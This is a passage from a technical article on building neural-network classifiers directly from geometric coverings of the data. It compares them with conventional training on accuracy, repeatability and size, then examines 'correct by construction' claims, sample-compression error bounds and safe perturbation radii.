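For the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first-layer nodes compute ReLU(−x), ReLU(−y) and ReLU(x + y − 1), wherever the tip is. These are the same three outward-facing nodes that represented this triangle at the start. Before the ReLU, each node computes a barycentric weight with its sign reversed, so the first layer also performs the simplicial-map network's test of whether a point lies in the simplex.

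Muñoz Ewald calls these cases "toy models", but a related result in the same paper is closer to real data. It needs no extra dimension and allows the inner class to lie in a backward cone that extends without limit and has fewer sides than there are measurements. The polytopes that Lee and colleagues found for single MNIST digits have four to eight faces. If the directions of the faces are linearly independent, as is very likely with so few faces in 784 dimensions, each polytope is a cone of this kind. These polytopes separate each digit from the rest with 99.99 percent accuracy, so MNIST nearly meets the result's condition for one digit against all the others.

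### Whether training finds these networks

All of these results are existence proofs for data of an assumed shape. Neither Chen and Muñoz Ewald's construction paper nor Muñoz Ewald's extension includes an experiment, so neither reports accuracy, even on a small dataset such as Iris.

Chen (2025), in *Derivation of Effective Gradient Flow Equations and Dynamical Truncation of Training Data*, studies whether training could produce the same collapse. The analysis uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. As a one-dimensional example, suppose a class has the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and zero loss requires moving them all to 5. A layer with its tip at b raises every value below b to b. Changing b therefore affects only those values, and b moves towards 5 at a speed equal to the fraction of the class below b times the distance from b to 5.

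If b starts at 1, it reaches 2 at time 1.15, 3 at time 1.96 and 4 at time 2.89. The whole class has then collapsed, and b approaches 5 exponentially. But if b starts below 1, it affects no value and never moves, although the loss is still positive.

Chen proves a version of this for more dimensions, but under strong simplifications. The loss measures distances in the input space instead of at the output, the final linear map stays fixed, and each layer affects only its own class. The weights can rotate the sectors but not widen them, which rules out the wide cones of the original construction. The proof also needs a favourable starting point, where the layer already cuts off more than 90 percent of the class along every coordinate of the rotated sectors, and the whole class must lie in the backward cone whenever the tip is close to its target. As in Lee and colleagues' theorem about polytopes,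 much of the solution is in place before training starts.

For the standard loss, Chen solves two special cases. In the first, every class has already collapsed, and the loss falls exponentially to zero if the starting weights meet a further condition. In the second, no layer has moved any training point, so the hidden layers never change and training only finds the best linear fit. Neither case shows a collapse developing during training. Chen also derives equations for layers that affect several classes at once, but leaves their analysis to future work.

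*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) gives an upper bound on the probability that stochastic gradient descent or its popular variant Adam reaches the lowest possible loss. The first part of the bound shrinks as a network gets deeper, because some layer is more likely to start with only negative weights and biases. Such a layer outputs 0 for every input from an earlier ReLU layer, so it can't learn. But in a layer with ten inputs and ten nodes, all 110 numbers would have to start negative, which is extremely unlikely. The second part is the probability that the lowest possible loss is exactly zero. The bound therefore doesn't rule out reaching the lowest loss on data for which a zero-loss network exists.

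Experiments with conventionally trained networks show something similar to the constructed collapse. Chen and Muñoz Ewald cite Papyan, Han and Donoho, who found in 2020 that variation within each class shrinks as training approaches zero loss, a phenomenon called neural collapse. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) proves a form of it for networks with one hidden layer. The proof applies to orthogonally separable data, in which inputs have positive inner products with others of their own class but not with those of other classes. The hidden-layer outputs of each class end up pointing in one direction but can differ in length, so they don't necessarily collapse to a single point.

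## What is gained and lost against conventional training

Neural collapse suggests that gradient descent can sometimes reach something close to a constructed network. Constructing one directly is therefore worthwhile only if it saves work, gives a better network, or gives one that people can check more easily. Daniel and Yeung mostly argue that their algorithm saves work, because it determines the network's size, has a definite end and gives repeatable results.

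### Size, stopping and repeatability

A covering determines how many nodes a network has, but only after the designer has made other choices.

| Design | Choices left to the designer | Building ends when | Size | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Number of coordinates, shortest side, shape limit, ε | Every box is pure, empty or impossible to cut | Two nodes per coordinate plus one, for each box; number of boxes not reported | 96% on Iris, 87% on Wine, 76% on MNIST |
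| Nearest-example cells | Measure of distance | Every example has a cell | Up to N² hidden nodes for N examples | That of the nearest-neighbour rule |
| Balls | Order of the examples, share of wrong labels allowed | Every example lies in a ball | One hidden node per ball | About 92% on Wine |
| Trees | Type of linear classifier | Every leaf is pure | 381 to 1,261 nodes for MNIST | Not reported |
| Polytopes | Starting network, accuracy target | The cover reaches the target | 57 hidden nodes for MNIST | Not reported |
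| Triangulations, trained version | Number and choice of corners, length of training | Training has run for a set number of rounds | 316 to 1,699 corners in the most accurate networks | 73–90% on artificial data, 92% on Iris |
| Collapsing layers | Angle, axis and tip for each class | The formulas have given every weight | One hidden layer per class | Not reported |

The network's size depends on the method used to fit its hyperplanes. Hajnal's ten binary networks for MNIST need almost twice as many nodes with the perceptron algorithm as with logistic regression. Each fit is iterative, so the construction still requires a decision about when to stop. Hajnal capped the fits at 1,000 iterations for the support vector machine and 100 passes through the data for the perceptron.

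Most covering algorithms stop when they have fitted the training data, which is little indication of how well they will do on new data. Conventional training has a more useful stopping rule, although Daniel and Yeung did not use it. The engineer sets aside some examples for validation and stops when accuracy on them no longer improves. In *Symbolic Branch Networks*, for example, Rodríguez-Salas (2025) stops after 100 rounds without improvement and restores the weights that did best on the validation examples. Someone has to choose how many rounds to wait, but the rule does respond to overfitting.

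The case for repeatability rests partly on a comparison with Daniel and Yeung's trained network, which was unusually unstable, with accuracy varying by 8 to 24 points between runs. Other trained networks vary far less. In *Partition of Unity Neural Networks for Interpretable Classification with Explicit Class Regions*, Aldroubi (2026) trained networks on MNIST from several random starts, and their accuracy typically varied by 0.15 points. *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (2026) gives a variation of 0.02 points for a large image model on CIFAR-10.

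Two networks that each misclassify 2.5 percent of images can still disagree on up to 5 percent of them. A construction without random choices gives the same network every time, which helps anyone who has to reproduce a particular decision. Fixing the random numbers makes conventional training repeatable too, at least on the same hardware and software.

Neither construction nor conventional training consistently needs fewer nodes. Constructed networks for MNIST range from Lee and colleagues' 57 hidden nodes to the 7,840 that the full-width version of the collapsing layers would need if that construction applied to the data. The nodes also differ in size, since one of Hajnal's first-layer nodes has 784 weights, while a node for one side of a box needs only one.

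### Building time and new data

The box network was quicker to build than the trained network on Iris but much slower on 2,000 MNIST images. Hajnal's single networks took between 6 and 35 minutes to build from all 60,000 images. The ten binary networks are independent, so separate processes could build them at the same time. With logistic regression, the slowest of the ten, for the digit 8, took 121 seconds to build, so ten processes would need about two minutes instead of the 15 minutes Hajnal's program took. A nearest-example network takes almost no time to build, but it compares every new input with all the stored examples.

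On small tables of data, the savings that Daniel and Yeung describe no longer set constructed networks apart, because some trained networks can now be used without building a new one for each table. These networks, called tabular foundation models, take a whole labelled table as input, together with the new rows to classify. According to *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), the first of them, TabPFN, learned from millions of synthetic datasets and can handle a real one of up to 1,000 examples in under a second without tuning. The user doesn't choose a network size, random start or stopping rule, because the developers made those choices once, in advance.

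Some coverings are easy to update when more data arrive. If a new example falls into a leaf of the wrong class, a tree network needs further splits only inside that leaf. Adding a corner to a Delaunay triangulation replaces only the simplices whose surrounding balls contain that corner. Reilly and colleagues designed their ball network for examples that arrive one at a time, so the same two rules handle new data.

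Adding one example can change other coverings throughout. Suppose Daniel and Yeung's starting box runs from 0 to 8 on some axis and a new example has the value 10. The box must grow to include it, which moves the first cut on that axis from 4 to 5 and moves all later cuts on it too. With collapsing layers, a new example that already lies in its own class's cone may require no change. If it lies outside the cone at some layer, that layer may need a new cone, and every later layer must then adjust to the changed outputs.

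Conventional training can continue from the existing weights, but training on the new examples alone often lowers accuracy on the old ones. Tabular foundation models avoid this problem because, as *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) notes, they make predictions without task-specific gradient updates. The user just adds the new rows to the table.

### Fixed coordinates and learned features

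The main loss comes from building regions out of points that are close together in the coordinates the covering receives. This works well for flower measurements, because flowers with similar measurements usually belong to the same species, but it often doesn't work well for pixels.

In this example, the images are black with white strokes, and each pixel is 0 or 1. A training image of the digit 1 has a vertical stroke 20 pixels high and 2 pixels wide. A training image of the digit 7 has the same stroke two columns further right, plus a horizontal bar at the top, 8 pixels wide and 2 high, that joins it from the left. The new image is a 1 whose stroke is where the 7's stroke is.

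The new image differs from the stored 1 in 80 pixels, 40 that changed from white to black and 40 from black to white, so the straight-line distance between them is √80, or about 8.9. It differs from the stored 7 only in the 16 pixels of the bar, so that distance is √16 = 4. The nearest-neighbour rule therefore classifies the new image as a 7. Even a completely black image would be closer to the stored 1, at √40, or about 6.3, than the same 1 shifted by two pixels.

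A better feature solves the problem. It is the largest number of white pixels inside any window of the image 8 pixels wide and 2 high. This number is 4 for a 1, wherever its stroke is, and 16 for the 7, so a single threshold at 10 separates the digits.

Convolutional networks detect patterns regardless of position, as Lutz, Arnould and colleagues (2022) note in *Sparse Tree-based Initialization for Neural Networks*. People design each node to apply the same small set of weights at every position, and gradient descent finds the weights that detect the patterns. An ordinary network in which every node has its own weight for every pixel has to learn from examples to recognize patterns that have shifted.

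Conventional training can use shifted and mirrored copies of images without enlarging the network. The recipe in *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) adds a four-pixel border to each CIFAR-10 image, cuts out a random piece of the original size and mirrors some of the pieces. This allows 9 × 9 = 81 positions and two orientations, or 162 versions of each image and about 7.3 million versions of the 45,000 training images. Gradient descent trains on only a sample of these. A covering that had to contain every version would have 162 times as many points to separate, and a nearest-example network would have 162 times as many cells.

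The resulting models are very stable when images shift. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a model designed for this stability gave the same answer in 99.9 percent of cases when CIFAR-10 images were shifted by whole pixels, with pixels pushed off one edge reappearing at the opposite edge.

Learned features also make the classes easier to separate. The 2026 study of vision transformers, which are image models that process a picture as a sequence of patches, tested a previously trained model. A linear classifier on its last-layer outputs scored 92.1 percent on CIFAR-10, and training the whole model further raised this to 99.0 percent. Flat boundaries in the learned space are thus nearly enough to separate the ten classes, even before the features have adapted to them.

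A designer can build a covering in such a space. Paluzo-Hidalgo and colleagues say that images need a step of this kind before their method applies. SIMAP reached 98 percent on MNIST using four numbers from a trained network, but with this approach gradient descent has already done the difficult part.

### What trained models achieve

On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer reaches 99.0 percent accuracy on held-out images, and the alias-free model reaches 98.4 percent. Lee and colleagues' polytopes fit the same dataset almost perfectly, but the fit included the test images, so it isn't comparable with those accuracies.

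On MNIST, the accuracy gap depends on whether a network uses the layout of the pixels. Aldroubi's networks, which treat an image as a list of 784 numbers, scored between 97.3 and 97.6 percent in 2026. Rodríguez-Salas reported 97.8 percent in 2025 for a network derived from trees. LHT, which computes its hyperplanes directly, reached 97.4 percent, so giving up gradient descent reduces accuracy only slightly here. Convolutional networks, which use the pixel layout, do better. LeNet-5 classified more than 99 percent of the test images correctly in 1998. Most of the loss on MNIST therefore seems to come from the fixed coordinates rather than from computing the weights directly.

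The accuracy gap is much smaller on small tables. In Aldroubi's tests on Iris, a small conventionally trained network scored 93.3 percent, slightly below the box network's 95 to 96 percent. XGBoost, a common standard for tables, builds a series of trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. In Rodríguez-Salas's tests, it scored 77.5 percent on Vehicle (846 examples), 91.0 percent on Vowel (990) and 98.8 percent on Car (1,728).

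Ordinary networks are often weak on small tables. On a breast cancer table, *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.886 for a version of TabPFN and 0.816 for an ordinary network. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) TabPFN's successors have moved further ahead. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that its strongest version leads every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning at least three out of four direct comparisons. Competition among the foundation models is close. *TabICLv2* (2026) found its model comparable to an earlier TabPFN version on tables with fewer than 10,000 rows.

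None of the works discussed here reports a network built from a covering at the scale of modern image or language models, which can have billions of weights. The largest network they describe whose structure comes from regions is Rodríguez-Salas's network for MNIST, with about 47,000 hidden nodes and, judging by its share of zero weights, about 900,000 connections. Gradient descent still adjusts some of its weights. Text would be harder to cover than images because words don't come with coordinates in which distance reflects meaning, and language models learn such coordinates during training.

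### Fine-tuning a constructed network

Gradient descent can also start from a constructed network. *Neural Random Forests* (Biau, Scornet and Welbl, 2016) uses Sethi's mapping to turn each tree in a random forest into a network. It replaces the step function with tanh, a curve that rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so that gradient descent has a slope to follow.

They tested this on seven tabular datasets where the task is to predict a number, using forests of 30 trees. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for three of them. The fine-tuned version shown is the one they found most accurate overall. It trains each tree's network separately and lets new connections form. The ordinary networks had the same number of nodes per layer, and the table shows the best of three depths.

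| Data | Random forest | Fine-tuned forest | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 8.39 | 6.28 | 10.18 |
| House prices | 4.78 | 4.34 | 7.81 |
| Protein structure | 5.06 | 4.82 | 6.11 |

The error fell by 25 percent for concrete, 9 percent for house prices and 5 percent for proteins. Fine-tuning improved on the forest on all seven datasets, but a safeguard helped. Biau and colleagues kept the forest's predictions if fine-tuning never lowered the error on the validation data. BART, another tree-based method, was even more accurate on six of the seven datasets.

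Lutz and colleagues used trees only to set the first two layers of a larger network and started the remaining layers at random. On Volkert, a table with several classes, accuracy rose from 72.2 percent with a fully random start to 74.1 percent when the first layers came from a random forest. On Covertype it stayed at 96.7 percent. On five tables with two classes, the AUC rose by 0.4 to 11.6 points on a scale of 100. The largest gain, on Heloc, partly reflects a poor baseline, because another kind of trained network also beat the random start there by ten points. Boosted trees alone did better than any of these networks on four of these five tables. Starting from trees didn't remove the need to choose settings, since each method went through 100 rounds of automatic tuning.

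Rodríguez-Salas tested fine-tuning more directly by comparing two versions of the same network. Each hidden node corresponds to a path through a tree, from the top to the last split before the leaves. In the frozen version, the weights taken from the trees stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the steps that rescale the nodes' inputs and outputs. In the refined version, gradient descent also adjusts the weights between the inputs and the hidden nodes. The table gives held-out accuracy in percent for some of the 28 datasets.

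| Data | Frozen | Refined | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| Letter (26 letters) | 87.9 | 97.4 | 95.8 |
| Vehicle | 83.0 | 83.4 | 77.5 |
| Contraceptive choice | 56.7 | 54.7 | 52.7 |
| Gesture phases | 52.7 | 56.9 | 66.4 |
| Mean of all 28 | 86.7 | 88.8 | 87.8 |

Refinement added about two points on average, but more than half of the datasets gained one point or less. The refined network was significantly better than XGBoost on 19 datasets and worse on 6, while the frozen one was better on 10 and worse on 12. Rodríguez-Salas used no other outside comparison, so it is still unknown how these networks would perform against TabPFN. Even the frozen version's results weren't always repeatable. On one text dataset, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 points between runs.

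It is doubtful that the nodes still stand for their regions after training. In Biau and colleagues' networks, the regions are blurred even before training. For an input well away from every split, a leaf's node has a weighted sum of 0.5 if the input is in the leaf and −1.5 if it took one wrong turn. A step function turns these sums into 1 and −1, but tanh with Biau and colleagues' settings gives 0.46 and −0.91. They acknowledge that an input then belongs to several leaves to different degrees. Training can then move the splits as well.

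Lutz and colleagues found that the first two layers kept their pattern of many near-zero weights during training. They conclude that these layers continue to detect the feature combinations that the trees found. But their evidence is histograms of all the weights in a layer, which can look the same even after individual splits have moved.

Rodríguez-Salas's nodes don't mark exact regions even before training, because the method discards the position and direction of each split. A node's weights encode only which features its path tests and how often the tree's paths use them. The XOR tree from earlier first tests x and then tests y on both branches. Its two paths cover opposite halves of the square, but both test x and y, so both nodes start with weights 1 and 1 and compute the same weighted sum for every input. Training can make them differ, but it doesn't guarantee that either node will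 represent the half it came from.

### Networks that learn their regions

Aldroubi instead uses gradient descent to learn the regions themselves. The networks are named after a partition of unity, a set of non-negative functions that add up to 1 at every point. In these networks, each function gives the probability of a class, and its region is where that probability is high.

The functions come from gates q₁, q₂, …, each of which gives a number between 0 and 1 for an input. With k classes there are k − 1 gates, and the probabilities are

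h₁ = q₁,
hᵢ = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qᵢ₋₁)·qᵢ for the classes in between,
hₖ = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₖ₋₁).

This is like dividing a cake. The first class gets a share q₁ of the whole cake, the second gets a share q₂ of what is left, and so on, and the last class gets the remainder. The shares always add up to 1, so the network doesn't need softmax.

A gate can have the shape of a ball. For a centre c, a radius r and a sharpness s, it computes

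q(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(r − |x − c|))),

where |x − c| is the distance from the input to the centre. With r = 2 and s = 5, the gate is 0.993 at distance 1, exactly 0.5 on the surface of the ball and 0.007 at distance 3. The older ball networks computed their centres and radii from the distances between examples. Here gradient descent adjusts all three quantities for all gates together. Other gates have the shape of ellipsoids or of shells with an inner and an outer boundary.

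A network needs very few parameters when the shape of its regions suits the data. On two concentric circles of points, a shell with four parameters scored 98.9 percent and an ordinary network with 1,218 scored 98.6 percent. On Iris, ellipsoids with 20 parameters scored 95.3 percent and an ordinary network with 1,315 scored 93.3 percent, a difference of only three of the 150 flowers. However, the designer has to guess a suitable shape, and Aldroubi recommends these gates mainly for data with few dimensions.

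The image results use conventional networks as gates instead of balls. For MNIST, each of the nine gates is a network with two hidden layers, so its region can have any shape and can't be described by a centre and radius. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small colour photographs, one shared network computes all the gates. Each class has 20 functions whose values add up to its probability, much as several balls can cover one class. This network scored 70.7 percent, compared with 71.8 percent for a standard convolutional network of similar size.

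With 2,000 functions in a row, a class late in the order can receive a large share only if nearly all the earlier gates are extremely close to 0. If 1,999 gates each took 0.1 percent of what was left, only 13.5 percent would remain.

These networks also lose the practical advantages of a construction, because an engineer still chooses the size of the gates and the length of training (20 passes through the data for MNIST), and training still starts from random weights.

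### Why a gate value is not a class probability

Aldroubi suggests reading the list of gate values as a record of how the network formed its answer. In one example, the input is an unclear image of the digit 7, and the classes are in order from 0 to 9. The gates for 2, 3 and 7 gave 0.31, 0.37 and 1.00, and the other gates before 7 gave 0.

| Class | Share still available | Gate | Class probability |
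|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

A gate gives the probability of its class if none of the earlier classes is correct. The gate for 7 is at its maximum, but the network gives 7 a probability of only 43 percent. The gate for 3 is higher than the gate for 2, but 3 is less likely. No probability is left for 8 or 9, so the gate for 8 has no effect here. Class 9 has no gate because it is the last class.

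If the classes were in another order, different gate values would be needed to give the same probabilities. With the order 7, 2, 3, the gate for 7 would be 0.43, the gate for 2 would be 0.31/0.57, or about 0.54, and the gate for 3 would be 1.00 instead of 0.37. A reader who took a high gate value as strong evidence for a class would draw opposite conclusions from two networks that give identical answers.

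Accuracy hardly depends on the order. Aldroubi trained the MNIST network with ten different orders, using the same three random starts for each. The mean accuracies ranged from 97.26 to 97.60 percent, and their standard deviation of 0.10 points was smaller than the typical variation between random starts.

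## What "correct by construction" covers

Accuracy figures describe how often a network was right in a test. "Correct-by-construction", the phrase Daniel and Yeung use for their box networks, suggests the stronger claim that the way a network is built rules out errors in advance. In software engineering, the phrase has a definite meaning that depends on a specification.

### Deriving a program from its specification

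The idea goes back at least to Edsger Dijkstra's *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968), which proposed controlling how programmers develop a program so that they produce "a priori correct programs", instead of proving a finished program correct.

*Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming* (Runge, Bordis and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works today. The developer first writes a precondition, which holds before the program runs, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. The program starts as an empty placeholder, which the developer fills in step by step using a small set of rules, checking a side condition each time. Every rule is sound, so if all the side conditions hold, the finished program meets the original specification.

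One example is a program that finds the largest number in a list. The precondition is that the list has at least one element. The postcondition is that the result is in the list and that no element is larger.

1. Set i to the first element and j to 1. Now i is in the list, and none of the first j elements is larger than i.
2. As long as j is smaller than the length of the list, compare i with the next element. If that element is larger, set i to it. Then raise j by 1. The statement in step 1 remains true.
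3. When j reaches the length of the list, the statement in step 1 has become the postcondition. Return i.

The loop must end because the length minus j falls by 1 on every pass. For the list 3, 7, 5, i is 3, then 7, then 7 again. The argument covers every list, including untested ones.

### The training labels as a specification

Daniel and Yeung don't write down a specification for their networks. The only part of their method that could serve as one is the list of training labels, which would require the network to give each training example the label it has in the data.

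This is a very weak specification because the labels determine the right answer only for the training examples, whereas the two conditions on the largest number determine it for infinitely many lists. A lookup table that stores the training examples and returns "class A" for every other input would also be correct by construction.

A finite list is also easy to check afterwards by running the network on all its training data, whereas nobody can run a program on every possible list of numbers. A conventionally trained network that classifies all its training data correctly also meets the specification, and conventionally trained networks often come close even when the labels are random. The construction adds only the knowledge in advance that the network will pass the check, and even that depends on three premises.

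### Where the argument for perfect training accuracy can fail

The argument runs as follows.

1. No two identical training points have different labels.
2. The regions are fine enough that every training point lies in a region containing only its own class.
3. The network outputs exactly the class of the region a point lies in.
4. Therefore, the network gives every training point its own label.

Real data can violate the first premise. Besides the duplicate in SVHN, Yang and colleagues found three pairs of duplicates in Restricted ImageNet, a collection of photographs in nine classes. Preparing the data can also create duplicates. For example, dropping the second coordinate turns a good mango at (0.2, 0.9) and a bad one at (0.2, 0.1) into the same point. Keeping only the first few PCA coordinates, as Daniel and Yeung did, never increases the straight-line distance between two points and usually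 reduces it. The premise therefore has to hold in the coordinates the covering algorithm receives, where the points may be less well separated than in the original measurements.

The second premise depends on the stopping rule. Daniel and Yeung's algorithm ends when "all training data are correctly classified, or a minimal scale has been reached", and stopping at the minimal scale can leave mixed boxes. Suitable limits on size and shape prevent this, but the designer must first compute the smallest distance between classes to set them. For the 60,000 MNIST images, this takes at most 1.8 billion comparisons. Hajnal's trees need no such limits because they keep splitting until every leaf is pure. Lee and colleagues stop at 99.99 percent accuracy, and the collapsing layers can't start on the raw MNIST images.

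The third premise fails for Daniel and Yeung's printed output formula, which can let a distant box outweigh the right one. Even a correct formula can fail on a computer, because computers round numbers. Suppose a training point at (0.1, 0.2) lies exactly on the side x + y = 0.3 of a triangle. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so the node for that side has a weighted sum of about −5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. The node then outputs 0, which puts the point outside its own region. Placing boundaries some distance from the training points avoids this.

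### Two labelings that agree on the training data

A reader could take "correct" to mean not only that the network has a perfect training score, but also that it classifies new cases correctly, gives the same answer when an input changes slightly, behaves sensibly far from the training data, or gives the answers its designers wanted.

The covering alone can't establish the claim about new cases. Suppose a buyer records only whether each mango is brown, soft and spotted. That makes eight kinds of mango, and the training data contains four of them. Two possible truths could agree on those four kinds and disagree on each of the others. The training data is the same under both, so the algorithm builds the same network (given the same random choices). If that network is right about all four new kinds under one truth, it is wrong about all four under the other.

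There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the four new kinds. Any network gets two of the four right on average across all 16, which is no better than tossing a coin. This is a small case of the "no free lunch" theorem. Daniel and Yeung cite the theorem when they discuss how to fill empty boxes, but it applies equally to new points in boxes that contain training examples.

The 16 labelings may not be equally plausible, since similar mangoes usually taste similar. That belief is reasonable, but it is an extra assumption that the covering algorithm relies on without testing. Any guarantee for new cases has to include a stated assumption of this kind about how they relate to the old ones.

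### A bound for new cases from the same source

If the training examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution, the error rate is the probability that the classifier gets a new case wrong. If a small part of the training data completely determines the classifier, the rest can serve as a test of it. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced bounds based on this idea, called sample-compression bounds, in 1986.

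Marchand and Shawe-Taylor (2002), in *The Set Covering Machine*, apply the idea to a classifier made of balls. In one version, a point is positive only if it passes every test in a short list. Each test asks whether the point is inside a ball around a positive example, or outside a ball around a negative one. As a network, this is a layer of ball nodes followed by an AND node. The algorithm repeatedly adds the test with the highest score, which is the number of remaining negative examples the test rejects, minus a penalty for each positive example it wrongly rejects. If r tests are enough to separate the training data and the penalty is infinite, the algorithm uses at most r times the natural logarithm of the number of negative examples. With r = 3 and 500 negative examples, that is at most 18 tests.

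Each ball has a training example at its centre and another on its border, so two examples determine it. If k of the N training examples determine the whole classifier, and it classifies all the others correctly, the bound follows in four steps.

1. Choose k positions in the training data in advance. The examples there determine a classifier, and the other N − k examples are new to it.
2. If its error rate is above ε, the probability that it gets all N − k of them right is below (1 − ε)^(N−k).
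3. The algorithm chooses the k examples after seeing the data, so the argument must cover every possible choice. There are C(N, k) of them, the number of ways to pick k items from N. The probability that any choice gives a misleading result is below C(N, k)(1 − ε)^(N−k).
4. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and simplifying gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error rate ≤ [ln C(N, k) + ln(1/δ)] / (N − k).

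The table works this out for 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Examples that determine the classifier | ln C(N, k) | ln(1/δ) | N − k | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95.6 | 3.0 | 980 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 689.5 | 3.0 | 500 | 1.38 |

With 20 examples, the error rate is at most about 10 percent. With 500, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Marchand and Shawe-Taylor skip the last simplification and use 1 − e^(−b), where b is the bound above. They call this bound "non trivial" because it is always below 1. For 500 examples it gives 0.75, which is still worse than the 0.5 error rate expected from guessing between two equally common classes.

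The calculation for 20 examples leaves out two small corrections. The k examples alone don't determine which of them are centres, and there are up to 2²⁰ possible sets of centres. The designer also usually doesn't know k in advance. Allowing for both raises the bound from 0.10 to about 0.12.

Marchand and Shawe-Taylor's own theorem also allows training errors, which it counts separately for positive and negative examples. *Revised Loss Bounds for the Set Covering Machine* (Hussain, Laviolette and colleagues, 2007), which Marchand and Shawe-Taylor co-wrote, showed that this theorem is false. The proof treats the number of positive examples as given but also multiplies by the probability of drawing that number. As a result, the formula can give a low error bound to a classifier that is often wrong. Suppose there are 500 examples of each class, and a single ball gives the right answer for all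 the negative examples but for only one positive example. This classifier is wrong about half the time, but the formula puts its error rate at about 6 percent or less. The 2007 paper replaces the formula with separate bounds for the two classes. The simpler bound derived above doesn't have this fault.

*Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023) gives much tighter results than earlier theory for algorithms with a property called preference. If such an algorithm does not select a particular subset of the examples, adding another example cannot make it select that subset. The bound approaches k/N as the data grows. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.04 for k = 20 and 0.55 for k = 500.

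The nearest-neighbour rule appears to qualify if both classes are present and there are no ties. The selected examples are those whose cells border a cell of another class. Removing any other example leaves this selection unchanged, and a new example that the rule misclassifies would have to be included in it. The selection may be small in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions nearly every cell borders nearly every other, so the number of selected examples, k, is close to the total number, N, and the bound is weak.

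### Which designs qualify

The requirement, as stated in *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024), is that a subset of the training data can completely define the model. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) lists decision trees, support vector machines, the perceptron and the set covering machine among the methods that meet it. A method may also use a short extra record, such as which examples are centres, if the bound also counts the possible records. The table applies this requirement to the designs described so far, with a separate row for each variant that needs its own answer.

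| Design | What determines the finished network | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | The outermost examples, and a record of the cuts and box labels | Yes, if the coordinates don't depend on the training data |
| Nearest-example cells | The examples whose cells border another class | Yes, but k may be close to N |
| Balls that only shrink | The prototypes and the examples that set their radii | Yes |
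| Balls with shifted centres | The average of all the examples in each ball | No |
| Trees with single-coordinate splits | Two examples and an axis for each split | Yes |
| Hajnal's trees with logistic regression | All the examples in each piece | No |
| Polytopes from gradient descent | All the examples | No |
| Triangulations with fixed labels | The examples in simplices with mixed labels | Yes, but k may be close to N |
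| Triangulations with learned scores | All the examples | No |
| Collapsing layers | The class averages | No |

The box networks in Daniel and Yeung's experiments fail the condition in the first row because PCA computes its coordinates from all the data it receives. A version using the original measurements would meet the condition, but the bound would be loose. Suppose 105 Iris flowers produce ten boxes. At most eight flowers determine the starting box. The nine cuts can form 4,862 tree shapes, with 4⁹ choices of axis and 3¹⁰ ways to label the boxes. The bound on the error rate is then 63 percent, while the error rate in Daniel and Yeung's tests was about 4 percent.

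A plain test set often gives a better guarantee, and it works for any classifier. If a network makes no errors on 200 examples that weren't used to build it, its error rate is below 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. However, this leaves the designer with 200 fewer examples for building the network.

Sample compression also applies to networks trained in the usual sense, not only to constructed ones. *Sample Compression Unleashed* reports tight bounds for DistilBERT, a language model, after training it with an algorithm that selects the examples to learn from. Bazinet and colleagues leave the trained network as it is and pair it with a simpler model that has a good error bound. Whenever the network is wrong, either the simpler model is also wrong or the two disagree. So if the simpler model errs on at most 10 percent of cases and they disagree on at most 3 percent, the network errs on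 at most 13 percent. Measuring the disagreement requires new examples but no labels. A small covering could serve as the simpler model and provide a guarantee for a more accurate network.

### How far an input can move before its label changes

A different guarantee is that small changes to a training example don't change its label. Suppose the smallest distance between training examples of different classes is d. If a training example is moved by less than d/2, it is still more than d/2 from every example of another class, so it is closer to its original position than to any of them. The nearest-neighbour rule therefore gives it the same label as before, so d/2 is a safe radius for every training example.

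Hagai and Weiss (2024) prove this in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, along with a version for new inputs. If a new input is closer by a margin m to an example of the right class than to any example of another class, its safe radius is m/2. An input without such a margin has no guarantee.

The table gives Yang and colleagues' measurements of d, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images. The distance is the largest change in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the changes that researchers usually test.

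| Images | Distance between classes | Safe radius | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

All four safe radii are larger than the perturbation size usually tested. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict, and they prove that a classifier with both exists if the full classes are as well separated as the samples. But their proof uses the distance to every possible member of a class, and a real classifier has only the training examples.

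Every MNIST test image is at least 0.812 from the nearest training image of a different digit, but it can be even farther from the nearest training image of its own digit. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* calls this misalignment. It explains why the nearest-neighbour rule with this distance did so badly on new digits despite the wide safe radius around every training image.

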